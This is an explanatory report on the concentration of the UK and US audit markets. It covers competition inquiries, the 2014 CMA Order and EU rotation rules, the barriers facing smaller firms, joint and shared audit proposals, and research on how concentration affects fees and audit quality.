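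The committee's main recommendation was that the Office of Fair Trading investigate the market, which the office had decided against doing in 2002. On 21 October 2011 the office referred the market to the Competition Commission, which could order changes. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market investigation* (2014), the office was concerned about high concentration and barriers to entering the market and changing auditors. It also thought there was a reasonable chance that suitable remedies existed.

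### Why companies seldom changed auditors

The Competition Commission's *Statutory audit services for large companies market investigation* (2013) found that an average of 2.4 percent of FTSE 350 companies changed auditors each year between 2001 and 2010, excluding former Andersen clients. About half of these changes coincided with events such as a merger or the company's entry into the FTSE 350, so even fewer companies changed auditors in search of a better offer.

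The audit market was much more concentrated in some industries than it was overall. In 2010 PwC earned 47.3 percent of the audit fees that FTSE 350 banks paid, KPMG 33.0 percent and Deloitte 19.7 percent. These shares give a concentration index of about 3,700, compared with 3,333 for three firms with equal shares.

The Competition Commission identified three reasons why companies stayed with their auditors. Managers had to spend a lot of time choosing a new auditor and teaching it about the business. A company that switched lost the old auditor's knowledge and faced a higher risk of a poor audit until the new firm caught up. Companies could not judge in advance whether another firm's audit would be better.

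An auditor that knows a company is reluctant to leave could take advantage of this, because each company negotiates its own fee and cannot rely on a going market price for protection.

For companies that changed auditors for reasons unconnected with a merger, the median fee fell by 17 percent in real terms in the first year. By the third year it was 2 percent higher than before the change. PwC submitted an analysis that controlled for other influences on fees, and it also showed a temporary reduction. In 29 tenders that the existing auditor won, the median fee rose by 2 percent.

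These figures suggest that companies could get a discount by changing auditors, but not that all the companies that stayed were overpaying. Those that switched may have had unusually high fees, and their new auditors may have accepted low fees at first to win the work.

The Competition Commission could not establish whether the firms' profits were excessive, because it had no reliable way to value a partnership's reputation or to separate partners' pay from profit. It also found too little evidence to conclude that the Big Four were tacitly colluding. Oxera had estimated the effect of concentration on fees, but the Commission decided not to, partly because it could identify too few separate markets to compare. Oxera, by then working for the mid-tier firms BDO and Grant Thornton, thought some version of the analysis was still worth trying.

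The Competition Commission nevertheless concluded that companies were paying higher prices for lower-quality audits than they would in a well-functioning market. It based this mainly on its reasoning about bargaining power, because it had not measured an overcharge.

### Whose interests auditors served

Competition can also fail if audit firms compete to please executives rather than shareholders. The Competition Commission regarded shareholders as the main customers for an audit, but found that they played little part in choosing the auditor, while executives had great influence.

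Managers and shareholders both want an auditor to catch serious errors, but they may disagree about matters of judgement, such as how much a company will recover from a customer that might not pay. Managers may prefer an optimistic figure that helps the company meet its profit forecast, and an auditor that wants to be reappointed has a reason to accept it.

Auditors also had reasons to resist pressure from managers. A firm known for giving in would lose its reputation, and the FRC inspected its work. The Competition Commission did not think these incentives, or supervision by audit committees, were strong enough. Shareholders could not easily see when an auditor had been too trusting, so they could not reward firms that were more sceptical.

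### Remedies and the 2014 Order

The Competition Commission first proposed a compulsory tender every five years. It settled on ten after some businesses and the FRC objected, as FM magazine's *UK regulator creates ten-year retendering requirement* (2013) reported. Cost was one of the main objections. KPMG estimated that an audit firm spent an average of £429,000 learning about a new client. The average FTSE 350 audit fee in 2010 was about £2.4 million, so a firm that also offered a 17 percent discount would give up roughly another £400,000 in the first year. KPMG had an interest in a high estimate, but a firm would need several years to recover these costs.

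The other remedies were meant to make auditors answer to shareholders and to help smaller firms. The Competition Commission wanted the FRC to inspect each FTSE 350 audit about every five years and wanted audit committees to publish the results. Shareholders would have an advisory vote on the audit committee's report. Lenders could no longer make a company choose its auditor from a set list, which was often limited to the Big Four.

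Some investors wanted to go further and make companies change auditors after a fixed period. A coalition of ten investors and investor bodies proposed a limit of 15 years, which Grant Thornton and Mazars also supported. The Big Four, BDO, the FRC and every FTSE 350 company that responded to the proposal opposed a compulsory change.

The Competition Commission rejected mandatory rotation of audit firms because excluding the existing auditor could weaken competition in a tender. Suppose four firms could audit a company for £2.0 million, £2.1 million, £2.4 million and £2.5 million, and the existing auditor is the cheapest. If all four bid, the existing auditor has to charge less than £2.1 million to win. If the law excludes it, the second firm can win by charging just under £2.4 million. A company loses more from the exclusion of a bidder when there are fewer firms.

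The Competition Commission also rejected joint audits. It thought companies would still want experienced global firms, so the benefit to smaller firms was too uncertain to justify the cost. The Competition Commission (2011) had said it would consider the risk that one of the four largest firms would leave the market, but none of its seven remedies provided for such an exit.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over in April 2014 and issued the final rules that September. Its Order, *The Statutory Audit Services for Large Companies Market Investigation* (2014), took effect on 1 January 2015 and has three main requirements:

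- A FTSE 350 company must hold a competitive tender at least every ten years.
- If it has not held one for five years, its audit committee must say when the next will be and why that date is best for shareholders.
- Only the audit committee may agree the audit fee and scope, run the tender, or influence the choice of the partner in charge.

The Order defines a competitive tender as one in which the company invites and evaluates bids from at least two auditors. Both can be Big Four firms. The House of Lords committee's proposal that companies invite a smaller firm every time did not become law.

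### The European reform, 2010–2016

The European Commission had started its own review in October 2010 with a consultation document, the Green Paper *Audit Policy: Lessons from the Crisis*. Auditors had approved the accounts of banks that later revealed huge losses and needed public rescues. The Green Paper also raised the concern that the Big Four might be "too big to fail", according to Oxera's *Auditors and the financial crisis*.

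Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible, published much stronger proposals in November 2011. Listed companies, banks and insurers would have to change auditors every six years, or every nine if they used joint auditors. The largest audit firms would have to become audit-only businesses, which would have removed many of the conflicts of interest that leave a company with only two possible auditors.

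The final law, Regulation 537/2014, requires companies to change auditors after ten years and lets member states extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a tender. It dropped the audit-only requirement. Instead, it bans auditors from selling certain non-audit services to their audit clients and caps their fees for the rest.

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee opposed the six-year limit and voted in 2013 for 14 years, with extensions to 25. The British government also negotiated for a longer limit, and according to the CMA's Order, the 20-year option matched the government's position. In the British inquiry, the Big Four had opposed compulsory changes of auditor and further restrictions on their other services.

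The law applied from June 2016, but companies with long-standing auditors had more time. Those that had kept the same auditor for at least 20 years had until June 2020 to replace it, and those with 11 to 19 years had until June 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority had delayed its own rules to fit this timetable, according to its *CMA finalises audit changes* (2014).

Three other European measures were intended to reduce dependence on the Big Four. A companion directive bans contract clauses that limit a company to certain categories of auditor, which is probably why the CMA left the British version out of its Order. Member states may let companies with joint auditors keep them for up to 24 years. This is a weak incentive to appoint joint auditors, because it adds only four years and both auditors can belong to the Big Four. National authorities must monitor the market and report on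 it at least every three years. They must consider the risk that repeated poor audits could cause an audit firm to fail, but the law does not require them to create a replacement.

The table compares the main decisions.

| Measure | House of Lords committee, 2011 | Competition Commission, 2013 | European law, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders | Every five years, with a smaller firm invited | Every ten years | Required to keep an auditor from ten to 20 years |
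| Compulsory change of auditor | Not recommended | Rejected | After ten years, extendable |
| Joint audits | Not convinced | Rejected | Optional, with a longer time limit |
| Clauses requiring a Big Four auditor | Study them | Ban | Ban |
| Failure of a large firm | Firms' own wind-down plans | No remedy | Monitoring of the risk |

### What changed

Companies now replace their auditors more often. The table shows how long FTSE 350 companies had kept their auditor, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Strategic Review of Market Remedies* (2026).

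| Years with the same auditor | 2012 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| 6 to 10 | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| 11 to 20 | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| 21 or more | 23% | 14% | 1% |

The share of companies with an auditor appointed in the previous five years or so more than doubled between 2012 and 2017. Some of these were new companies that had never changed auditors, but new companies alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Very long audit relationships had almost disappeared by 2024, as the European deadlines required.

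The Order was only partly responsible for the increase in auditor changes. In 2012 the FRC had already told FTSE 350 companies to hold a tender every ten years or explain why they had not. By the time the CMA published the Order in September 2014, a record number of companies had changed auditors in the previous 12 to 18 months. In March 2026 the FRC asked the CMA to remove the Order, arguing that other rules now serve the same purpose, though it acknowledged that some of them are not legally binding.

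The Big Four's share fell much less. Firms outside the Big Four audited 3 percent of FTSE 350 companies in 2010 and 13 percent in 2024, an increase from about 11 companies to about 45. Their share of audits in a wider market that includes smaller listed companies, banks and insurers rose from 17 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2024.

Counting audits makes this progress look larger than it is, because a small company's audit counts as much as a global bank's. In 2010 the smaller firms did 3 percent of FTSE 350 audits but earned only 0.4 percent of the fees. If their clients in 2024 were as small compared with the rest, their 13 percent of the audits would have earned them less than 2 percent of the fees.

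### More switching among the same four firms

A rule that makes companies change auditors reduces the Big Four's combined share only if some of those companies choose a firm outside the group. If Deloitte and EY only exchange clients with each other, for example, both can lose clients constantly without either becoming smaller.

American figures suggest that few companies might leave the Big Four for a smaller firm. In GAO's 2008 study, only about 7 percent of the large companies that left a Big Four firm chose a midsize one. If 2.4 percent of FTSE 350 companies changed auditors each year and chose midsize firms at the same rate, about six would leave the Big Four in ten years. If 10 percent changed auditors each year, about 26 would leave, and the Big Four's share would fall from 97 percent to about 90 percent. These estimates leave out companies that move to the Big Four, which would make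 the change even smaller.

The rules can also reduce a company's choice when it must change auditor. A British company must replace its auditor after 20 years, which usually leaves three large firms, and the independence rules may exclude some of these. The finance director of one company told the Competition Commission that a compulsory change would have left it with a single firm. The fixed deadline does, however, give companies time to end conflicting contracts with other firms.

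Companies would get no such notice of a sudden closure. More audit committees have recently chosen an auditor, which might help them replace one faster than Andersen's clients did. But the largest companies would still be choosing among the three surviving firms, so regulators have little more freedom to close one of the Big Four than they had in 2006.

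## Why smaller firms rarely audit the largest companies

In May 2026 Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 of the FTSE 100 companies and EY audited 22. Mid-tier firms, which rank below the Big Four, audited the other three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). If more mid-tier firms could audit companies of this size, regulators could close one of the Big Four with less disruption. But most smaller firms do not compete for these clients, and those that do face several obstacles at once.

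### Staff and expertise

A large multinational's audit can occupy hundreds of people. In 2003, GAO said that a lack of staff, expertise and global reach was perhaps the hardest problem for smaller firms. KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four by staff, was more than five times the size of Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest firm. Of 129 large companies that ruled out leaving the Big Four, 117 said smaller firms' capacity was an important reason, and the same number cited technical skill.

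The table shows how the gap grew as the largest firms merged. The figures are averages per firm for American operations, with revenue adjusted for inflation.

| | Big Eight, 1988 | Next four, 1988 | Big Four, 2002 | Next four, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 1,126 | 364 | 2,029 | 292 |
| Other professional staff | 10,991 | 2,118 | 15,664 | 1,532 |
| Revenue | $1,566 million | $288 million | $4,468 million | $290 million |

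In 1988, a leading firm had about five times as many professional staff as a firm in the next group, and in 2002 it had ten times as many. The gap widened partly because Laventhol & Horwath went bankrupt and a smaller firm took its place in that second group.

Smaller firms lack the capacity to win the largest clients, and they need large clients to build it. Suppose an audit requires 300 people and a firm has 1,500. The firm can take a fifth of its staff away from other clients, or hire 300 more people before it knows whether it will win the work. If it hires them and loses the bid, it has to pay people who have nothing to do. Even if it wins, it may depend so heavily on the new client's fee that it hesitates to challenge that client's accounts.

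FTSE 350 companies paid £1.37 billion for audits in 2024, and the top ten paid 31 percent of it, an average of about £42 million each, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025). Firms outside the Big Four earned 2 percent, about £27 million, from all their FTSE 350 clients, so winning one average top-ten audit would more than double their combined income from these clients.

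Smaller firms also told GAO in 2003 that they lost specialists to the Big Four, which could pay more. Software may eventually reduce the number of people an audit needs, and smaller firms can buy tools they could not develop themselves. But British inspectors saw little use of generative AI in the audits they examined in 2025–26, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026).

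### Global reach

A company with foreign subsidiaries needs auditors in each country. In 2002 the Big Four networks had an average of more than 75,000 professional staff worldwide, not counting partners, while the next three had about 14,000.

Large companies also doubted that smaller networks worked as one organisation. Market participants described them to GAO as associations or cooperatives whose members shared fewer resources and controls than the Big Four's member firms. A client could not assume that affiliates in different countries would follow the same procedures. Some companies did not know that the smaller firms had foreign operations.

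Mid-tier firms have tried to close this gap by combining. In 2024, for example, the American firm Forvis and the international firm Mazars formed a joint network. The network serves clients under a single name in more countries, but the firms still have to make their methods and standards consistent.

### Reputation with investors and underwriters

Investors cannot easily judge an audit, so they look at who signed it. Of the 148 large companies that had answered GAO's survey by July 2003, 121 said reputation was important in choosing an auditor. Some companies thought a smaller firm could handle certain large audits but doubted that a board would consider such a firm.

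Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors, have a further reason to prefer the Big Four, even if they think a smaller firm's work is just as good. Under American law, investors can sue both the underwriter and the auditor over a serious error in the offering documents, and an auditor with more capital can pay more of the damages.

GAO cited research suggesting that companies with one of the largest auditors sold shares at a smaller discount when they went public. This is weak evidence that the auditor's name raised the price, because companies that choose a large auditor may be safer investments anyway.

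Inspection results now give companies a better reason to avoid some smaller firms. In the 2025–26 British inspections, at least 89 percent of the audits examined at each Big Four firm were good or needed only limited improvement. At BDO, seven out of 14 met that standard, according to the firm's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026). The FRC called the level of recurring faults at BDO unacceptable. At firms outside the largest six, 46 percent of audits met the standard, up from 38 percent the year before.

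The last figure comes from only 13 inspections, and the regulator inspects different firms each year. Professional bodies also inspected audits that many of these firms did for private companies, charities and other less prominent clients, and 92 percent passed. The FRC thinks the size and complexity of the audits may explain part of the difference, which would fit the idea that smaller firms lack practice with demanding clients. But the two sets of inspectors may also judge audits differently.

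The FRC has offered smaller firms lighter supervision in 2026 and 2027 if they commit to improving their internal quality systems. Thirteen firms had joined by July 2026. The programme gives firms time to improve before they grow, but with fewer inspections the regulator may take longer to notice a bad audit.

### Lawsuits and insurance

If a large company collapses, its shareholders may lose billions and sue the auditor, and a smaller firm has less capital to pay their claims. It also has fewer clients over which to spread the cost of insurance. In 2003, 38 of 46 audit firms told GAO that litigation and insurance had pushed up their costs considerably.

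Many firms decided that large clients were not worth the risk. Of the 47 that answered GAO's survey, 79 percent had no plans to audit companies with revenue of $5 billion or more within five years. In the later study, GAO found that over 70 percent of midsize and smaller firms were not trying to win large public companies as clients. They could grow by auditing private companies and smaller listed ones, or by selling other services.

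Some British firms have made the same choice more recently. The FRC dropped Grant Thornton from its annual inspection of top-tier firms in 2024, after the firm stopped bidding for many of the largest clients, according to *FRC warns BDO of need to improve audit quality*. The number of firms auditing listed companies outside the FTSE 350 fell by 12 percent that year. Smaller firms as a group have gained audits, but only 16 firms of any size audited more than ten public-interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers.

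### Capital and licences

A smaller firm has to spend money on growth years before that growth brings in fees. A partnership has to borrow the money, merge or ask its partners to pay. A partner close to retirement has little reason to pay for an expansion that may take ten years to succeed. Paul Boyle, a former chief executive of the FRC, has recommended changing the British rules that reserve control of audit firms for qualified auditors, according to Board Agenda.

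Private-equity funds, which buy stakes in businesses to sell them later at a profit, get around such rules in the United States. The firm splits in two, with accountants keeping the audit practice and outsiders investing in the tax and consulting business. Investors led by New Mountain Capital bought a majority stake in Grant Thornton's American non-audit business this way in 2024.

Britain had seen fairly few completed deals by July 2026, and most involved firms that wanted capital to grow. The FRC thinks the money could pay for technology and specialists, but warns that some deals may load firms with debt. A heavily indebted firm would be less able to survive a lawsuit. Investors might also prefer to expand consulting, where profits may come sooner.

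There is no sign yet that outside investment has broken the Big Four's hold on the largest clients. In 2024, 29 FTSE 350 companies changed auditors, and every one moved from one Big Four firm to another. No company left the Big Four for a smaller firm in 2023 either. But these figures are too early to show the effect of the latest investments.

Licensing is probably the least important barrier. Each American state licenses its own accountants, so a regional firm used to have to spend time and money on licensing whenever it expanded into another state. By July 2003 only 23 of the 54 states and other jurisdictions had agreed to treat each other's qualifications as equivalent. Nearly all have since made it easier for accountants licensed elsewhere to practise there. British firms must register with the FRC to audit public-interest entities, and the FRC can attach conditions to their registration.

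### Could smaller firms merge into a fifth large one?

A merger would give smaller firms more staff, offices and capital at once. GAO simulated one using Doogar and Easley's model, in which clients choose auditors only on price. The simulation combined Grant Thornton, BDO Seidman, McGladrey & Pullen, Moss Adams and BKD, the five firms with the most partners after the Big Four. GAO then varied the merged firm's efficiency, measured by its ratio of staff to partners.

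| Market in 2002 | The five firms' share | Big Four's share |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| Simulated, no merger | 4.5% | 70.1% |
| Merger, no gain in efficiency | 4.2% | 70.4% |
| Merger, some gain | 6.4% | 68.9% |
| Merger, as efficient as the Big Four | 11.2% | 65.4% |

GAO found that, at best, the merged firm's share would be only 2.6 percentage points above the five firms' actual share. Measured against the simulated market before the merger, the share more than doubles, from 4.5 to 11.2 percent. A smaller gain in efficiency lifts it from 4.5 to 6.4 percent, but in this model a merger that brings no gain in efficiency does not raise the share. To exceed the five firms' actual share, the new firm has to become as efficient as the Big Four.

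Even a market share of 11.2 percent would not have made the merged firm a rival for the largest audits. The shares are based on the logarithm of clients' assets, which gives small companies a lot of weight. By that measure the Big Four had 68 percent of the market, but they audited more than 95 percent of clients' actual assets. The model also leaves out reputation and global reach, which would have held the new firm back further.

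Thirty of the firms GAO surveyed had merged with or bought another firm since 1987. None said this had enabled it to serve large clients it could not serve before, though 27 percent said it had increased an ability they already had. Smaller firms have continued to merge, and Moss Adams joined Baker Tilly in 2025. But they would still have to persuade large companies to hire them, and Britain considered requiring large companies to use smaller firms.

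### Joint audits and a cap on market share, 2018–2019

The 2018 collapse of Carillion, a British construction company, led to several reviews of auditing. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that two firms jointly audit each FTSE 350 company, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the smaller firm would gain experience with a large client, and each auditor would review the other's work.

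The CMA also considered a cap on the Big Four's market share, which would have reserved some major audits for other firms. If the cap counted audits, the Big Four could comply by giving up their smallest or riskiest clients. Smaller firms already had 13 percent of FTSE 350 audits in 2024 but only 2 percent of the fees, so capping the Big Four at 90 percent of audits would have changed nothing. A cap based on fees would open up larger audits, but some companies might then have to hire a firm that was not ready for the work.

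The CMA dropped the cap from its final recommendations of April 2019 but kept joint audits. In his *Letter from Andrew Tyrie to Greg Clark* (2019), Tyrie, the CMA's chairman, told the government that joint audits would increase smaller firms' capacity, widen choice and so improve quality. Under the proposal, a company could avoid a joint audit by appointing a smaller firm as its only auditor.

The two firms would share liability for the audit, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019). This would give each a reason to check the other's work carefully. It would also increase the risk of lawsuits for the smaller firm, which could face a claim over the larger firm's work.

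France, where the law requires joint audits, offers some support for the CMA's view. Mazars has shared the audits of some of the largest French companies, so a firm outside the Big Four can do such work when companies have to appoint two auditors. French law allows companies to choose two Big Four firms, which the CMA's proposal would have prevented.

The French experience is less useful for judging the objections on cost and quality. Both firms must understand the whole group and coordinate their work, so a joint audit should cost more unless competition lowers the price. Two reviewers may catch more errors, or miss some because each relies on the other. A fair test would compare similar French companies with one auditor and with two, but the law leaves few large companies with only one. Differences in company law and in the risk of lawsuits also affect comparisons with other countries.

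Joint audits also make it easier for a regulator to close a large firm. If PwC and BDO jointly audited a bank and PwC closed, BDO would already know the bank's business, and the bank would have to replace only one of its two auditors.

### Managed shared audit, 2021–2026

The British government chose a milder version in its white paper of March 2021. Under "managed shared audit", a smaller firm would audit some of a group's subsidiaries, while the main auditor would remain responsible for the opinion on the whole group. The smaller firm's share would be at least 10 percent, and preferably nearer 30 percent, of measures such as the group's audit fee, revenue, profit or assets, according to PKF's *Audit and corporate governance reforms*. In 2022 the government confirmed that British FTSE 350 companies would have to share their audits in this way or appoint a smaller firm as sole auditor, according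 to HSF Kramer's (2022) summary of the later BEIS proposals.

A shared audit involves less duplication than a joint audit and gives the smaller firm a more manageable job, but smaller firms would still have had to grow quickly. The Big Four earned about £1.34 billion from FTSE 350 audits in 2024, so 10 percent of that work would be worth roughly £134 million and 30 percent about £403 million, or five to 15 times what smaller firms earned from FTSE 350 companies that year. Half of BDO's inspected audits were below standard, so growing that much so quickly could have lowered quality before it improved choice.

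Shared audits would also do less than joint audits to prepare a company for the loss of its main auditor. A firm that has audited a few subsidiaries knows part of the business, but it has not signed the opinion on the group's accounts or dealt with the hardest judgements in them.

The government abandoned its wider audit bill in January 2026. By then managed shared audit had "long since faded from discussion", according to the journalist Gavin Hinks. British companies can still hire a smaller firm to audit some of their subsidiaries, but no rule requires them to.

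## Whether concentration raised fees or lowered quality

Researchers have found some evidence that audit fees rose because Andersen disappeared, but they disagree about whether concentration makes audits worse. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimates what American companies would lose if one of the Big Four disappeared, and is probably the most useful academic work for a regulator thinking of closing a firm.

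### Why cause is hard to establish

American audit fees rose after 2002, the year Andersen closed and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave auditors more work. Comparing fees before and after 2002 therefore cannot separate the effect of losing a competitor from that of the new law. Ascher, in *The Audit Industry* (2008), found general agreement that the law had contributed more to the increase.

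Researchers can instead compare cities or industries in the same year, but cities and industries differ in their companies as well as their auditors. A city may have a concentrated audit market because it is home to a few very large companies. Large companies have complicated accounts, so their audit fees would be high even if many firms competed for the work.

Most studies deal with this by adjusting fees for each client's size, industry and other characteristics. In a later article, *Audit firms face downward-sloping demand curves* (2017), Gerakos and Syverson explain why the adjustment can mislead. A company that is likely to be sued costs more to audit. It may also be willing to pay more for a good audit, because a good audit makes a lawsuit less likely. In their simplified model, an audit firm with some control over its price charges

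fee = (*A* + *C*)/2 + (*b* + *d*)/2 × *LR*

Here *LR* is the risk of a lawsuit, *b* is the amount each unit of risk adds to the cost of the audit, and *d* is the amount it adds to what the client will pay. *A* and *C* are demand and cost without that risk. If a unit of risk adds $20,000 to the cost and $60,000 to what the client will pay, the fee rises by $40,000. A researcher who treated the whole increase as extra cost would estimate that cost at twice its true amount.

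The concentration index is an imperfect guide too, because fierce competition can also leave only a few efficient firms.

Quality is even harder to measure than price, because outsiders rarely see an auditor's work. Researchers instead look for signs of poor auditing in companies' published accounts. One sign is a restatement, a correction to accounts already published. Another is unusually large accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received in cash. Managers have to estimate many accruals, so unusually large ones may mean that managers inflated the profit and the auditor allowed it.

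Large accruals and restatements can both be misleading signs of poor audit quality. A fast-growing company may have large accruals without manipulating its earnings. A restatement shows that an auditor missed an error, but also that someone later found it.

### What is known about fees

Studies that relate audit fees to concentration within each industry have produced very different results. GAO found a small effect in the United States, while Oxera estimated that one merger raised fees for the merged firm's clients by 12 percent.

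Andersen's collapse provides a better test. Andersen's market share varied by industry, so if losing a competitor raised fees, they should have risen most where its share had been largest. Gerakos and Syverson found this pattern, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014), a business school magazine. Fees rose by 0.15 percent for each percentage point of an industry's assets that Andersen had audited, which would be 3 percent in an industry where it had audited 20 percent of the assets. The effect lasted at least until 2010.

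The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cannot easily explain this result, because it applied to every industry. It could do so only if the new duties happened to cost the most in the industries that Andersen had served. Some of the fee increase may also have come from audit firms charging Andersen's former clients more for the risk of inheriting bad accounts.

Mergers are harder to interpret than a collapse because losing a competitor may raise fees, while any efficiency gains at the combined firm may lower them. Kitto (2023), in *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency*, studies mergers among firms outside the Big Four. These firms rarely compete for the largest clients, so their mergers are weak evidence of what would happen if four large firms became three.

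The evidence that the large firms have some power over their prices is stronger. Gerakos and Syverson examined the choices of former Andersen clients, who all had to find a new auditor, so reluctance to switch could not affect their decisions. They estimated that when a firm raised its fee by 1 percent, the chance that one of these clients would hire it fell by about 1.6 percent. In a perfectly competitive market, even a tiny increase would lose the client.

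Economists can use this figure, called the elasticity of demand, to estimate how far a firm's price exceeds its marginal cost, the cost of doing one more audit. If *e* is the elasticity without its minus sign, a firm that maximises its profit charges *e*/(*e* − 1) times its marginal cost. An elasticity of 1.6 gives 1.6/0.6, or about 2.67, so an audit priced at $1 million would add about $375,000 to the firm's costs.

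Not all of the remaining $625,000 is profit, because it also has to cover costs that do not depend on any single client, and firms may spend much of it competing for business in other ways. Gerakos and Syverson compare audit firms to estate agents, who earn high commissions but spend much of the money looking for clients.

The estimate also doesn't show that concentration created this power. Companies may see Deloitte and KPMG as different enough to pay extra for the one they prefer, and they might have done the same when there were eight large firms. To measure the effect of the mergers, researchers would need a similar estimate from the 1980s.

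Direct evidence of collusion is scarce. Ascher found no American antitrust cases against the large firms, although Italy fined the former Big Six for anticompetitive practices in 2000.

The Big Four's share of fees is well above their share of clients. In 2010 they did 67 percent of American public-company audits and collected over 94 percent of the fees, according to Gerakos and Syverson. Their average fee was therefore nearly eight times other firms' average, no doubt mainly because they audit the largest companies. Hood (2026) reported in *Audit* in August that fees were higher and clients fewer, and that the Big Four still took most of the fees. In Britain they earned about 98 percent of the audit fees FTSE 350 companies paid in 2024.

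Some American companies outside the Big Four's usual market also have fewer firms to choose from. Midsize firms, including Armanino and CLA, have stopped auditing public companies, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*

### What is known about quality: American cities

In theory, concentration could raise or lower audit quality. An auditor with few competitors may become careless because its clients have no better firm to switch to. But the lack of alternatives also makes it harder for a client to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, so the auditor can insist on changes to the accounts with less risk of losing the client.

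Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, compared American metropolitan areas between 2003 and 2009. They concluded that auditors tolerated more earnings management, the practice of choosing accounting estimates to reach a desired profit, where the audit market was more concentrated.

Boone and his colleagues drew part of their evidence from analysts' profit forecasts. A company about to miss a forecast by one cent a share has a strong reason to adjust an accounting estimate. If unusually many companies narrowly beat their forecasts and few narrowly miss, their auditors are probably being lenient. The researchers found that companies in more concentrated markets were more likely to narrowly beat the forecast. They attributed this to complacency among auditors in a market dominated by the Big Four.

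Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang (2013), in *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, also compared metropolitan areas but reached the opposite conclusion. They judged quality by companies' accruals and found higher quality where the concentration index was higher.

Evidence from restatements is consistent with this. *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (Newton, Wang and Wilkins, 2013) found that in areas where auditors faced more competition, companies were more likely to issue restatements after failing to apply the accounting rules. The difference was large enough to matter economically.

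Opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor that will approve what another would not, may explain why. Newton, Persellin and colleagues studied auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls, the checks a company makes on its own bookkeeping, in *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition* (2016). They found that companies succeeded in shopping for favourable opinions, mostly in competitive markets. Among companies that dismissed their auditor, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period, when the company would have had a better idea of what the auditor would report.

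These results may be compatible. An auditor with little competition could be firm about serious errors, which lead to restatements, yet lenient about a small estimate that lets a company barely meet a target it would otherwise have missed. But the cities differ in ways that are hard to adjust for. A large city with many auditors may attract young, fast-growing companies, which could restate their accounts more often regardless of who audits them.

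### What is known about quality: comparisons across countries

Auditors need a national licence, so each country is to some extent a separate audit market. *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) covers 55,408 sets of annual accounts from Big Four clients in 42 countries between 1999 and 2007. The data for the early years include Andersen's clients.

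The first measure of concentration was the share of companies that the Big Four audited together, which ranged from 17 percent in China to 93 percent in Hungary. The second was how unevenly the Big Four divided those clients among themselves, measured by applying the concentration index to those four firms alone. The index averaged 3,800 across industries in the United States, the lowest of any country. In Poland it averaged 9,800, which means that one firm had almost all the Big Four's business in a typical industry.

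Francis and colleagues treated small accruals and a willingness to report losses as signs of a good audit, because managers usually prefer to show a profit. The table gives the differences between markets with low and high concentration of each kind.

| Sign of quality | Larger combined share for the Big Four | Clients divided less evenly among the Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| Total accruals | 9.8% smaller | 3.8% larger |
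| Abnormal accruals | 7.3% smaller | 3.8% larger |
| Likelihood of reporting a profit | 2.6% lower | 1.1% higher |

Abnormal accruals are those that a company's sales, assets and profitability do not explain. Both accrual figures are percentages of average total accruals. Clients also recorded losses more promptly where the Big Four had a larger combined share, and less promptly where one or two of the four dominated.

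The first column contradicts the claim that the Big Four's dominance lowers quality, but does not prove that it raises quality. Clients of smaller audit firms also had better accounts in markets where the Big Four had a large share. Francis and colleagues suggest that some markets demand better audits, which drives weak auditors out. If so, this demand would explain both the higher quality and the Big Four's success.

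That explanation fits the second column less well. In countries where one or two large firms dominated, quality was lower for Big Four clients, whether they used the leading firm or the smallest of the four. Clients of firms outside the Big Four showed no such difference, though an unmeasured feature of the country or its companies would probably have affected them too.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The database had errors in its auditor records from 2005 onwards, so the researchers assumed that each company kept its 2004 auditor for the next three years. When they left those years out, the effects were in the same direction, but the estimated effects on total accruals were about four times as large.

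If the second result is right, the effect of closing a large firm would depend on where its clients went. If most of them joined one survivor, the three remaining large firms would divide the market less evenly, and their audits might all get worse. Andersen's exit seems to have done little damage of this kind, since the average index rose only from 6,300 to 6,600, a statistically insignificant change.

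Studies of concentration compare one group of audits with another, so they do not show whether audits in general are good. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) address that question in *The State of Audit Quality*. They define quality as accuracy and conclude that public-company audits are better than people generally think.

Regulators have dismissed this kind of definition as simplistic. An inspector may fail an audit because the auditor collected too little evidence, even if the company's figures are correct. Accurate accounts may also owe more to honest managers than to a careful auditor, so a high rate of accuracy is only partly reassuring about how well the firms audit.

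### How much clients value their own auditor

GAO's 2003 model assumed that clients care only about price. Gerakos and Syverson instead worked out what clients care about from the auditors they actually hired. In their model, a company can choose any of the Big Four or a smaller firm, with all the smaller firms treated as one option. Each option has a value to the company:

*U* = *δ* − *α* ln(*p*) + *βx* + *ε*

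A company hires the audit firm with the highest *U*. Here *δ* is the firm's appeal to all companies, *p* is its fee, and *α* measures how much companies dislike higher fees. The term *βx* lets preferences among firms vary with company features such as size or foreign sales, and *ε* covers everything the researchers cannot observe.

Because *ε* is unknown, the model can predict only the probability of each choice. If *V* is the part of *U* that the researchers can calculate, then under a standard assumption about *ε*, the probability that a company hires a particular firm is *e*^*V* for that firm divided by the sum of *e*^*V* for all the options. The researchers then find the values of *δ*, *α* and *β* that best fit the choices companies made. Companies disclose only the fee they pay their own auditor, so the researchers also had to predict what each of the other firms would have charged.

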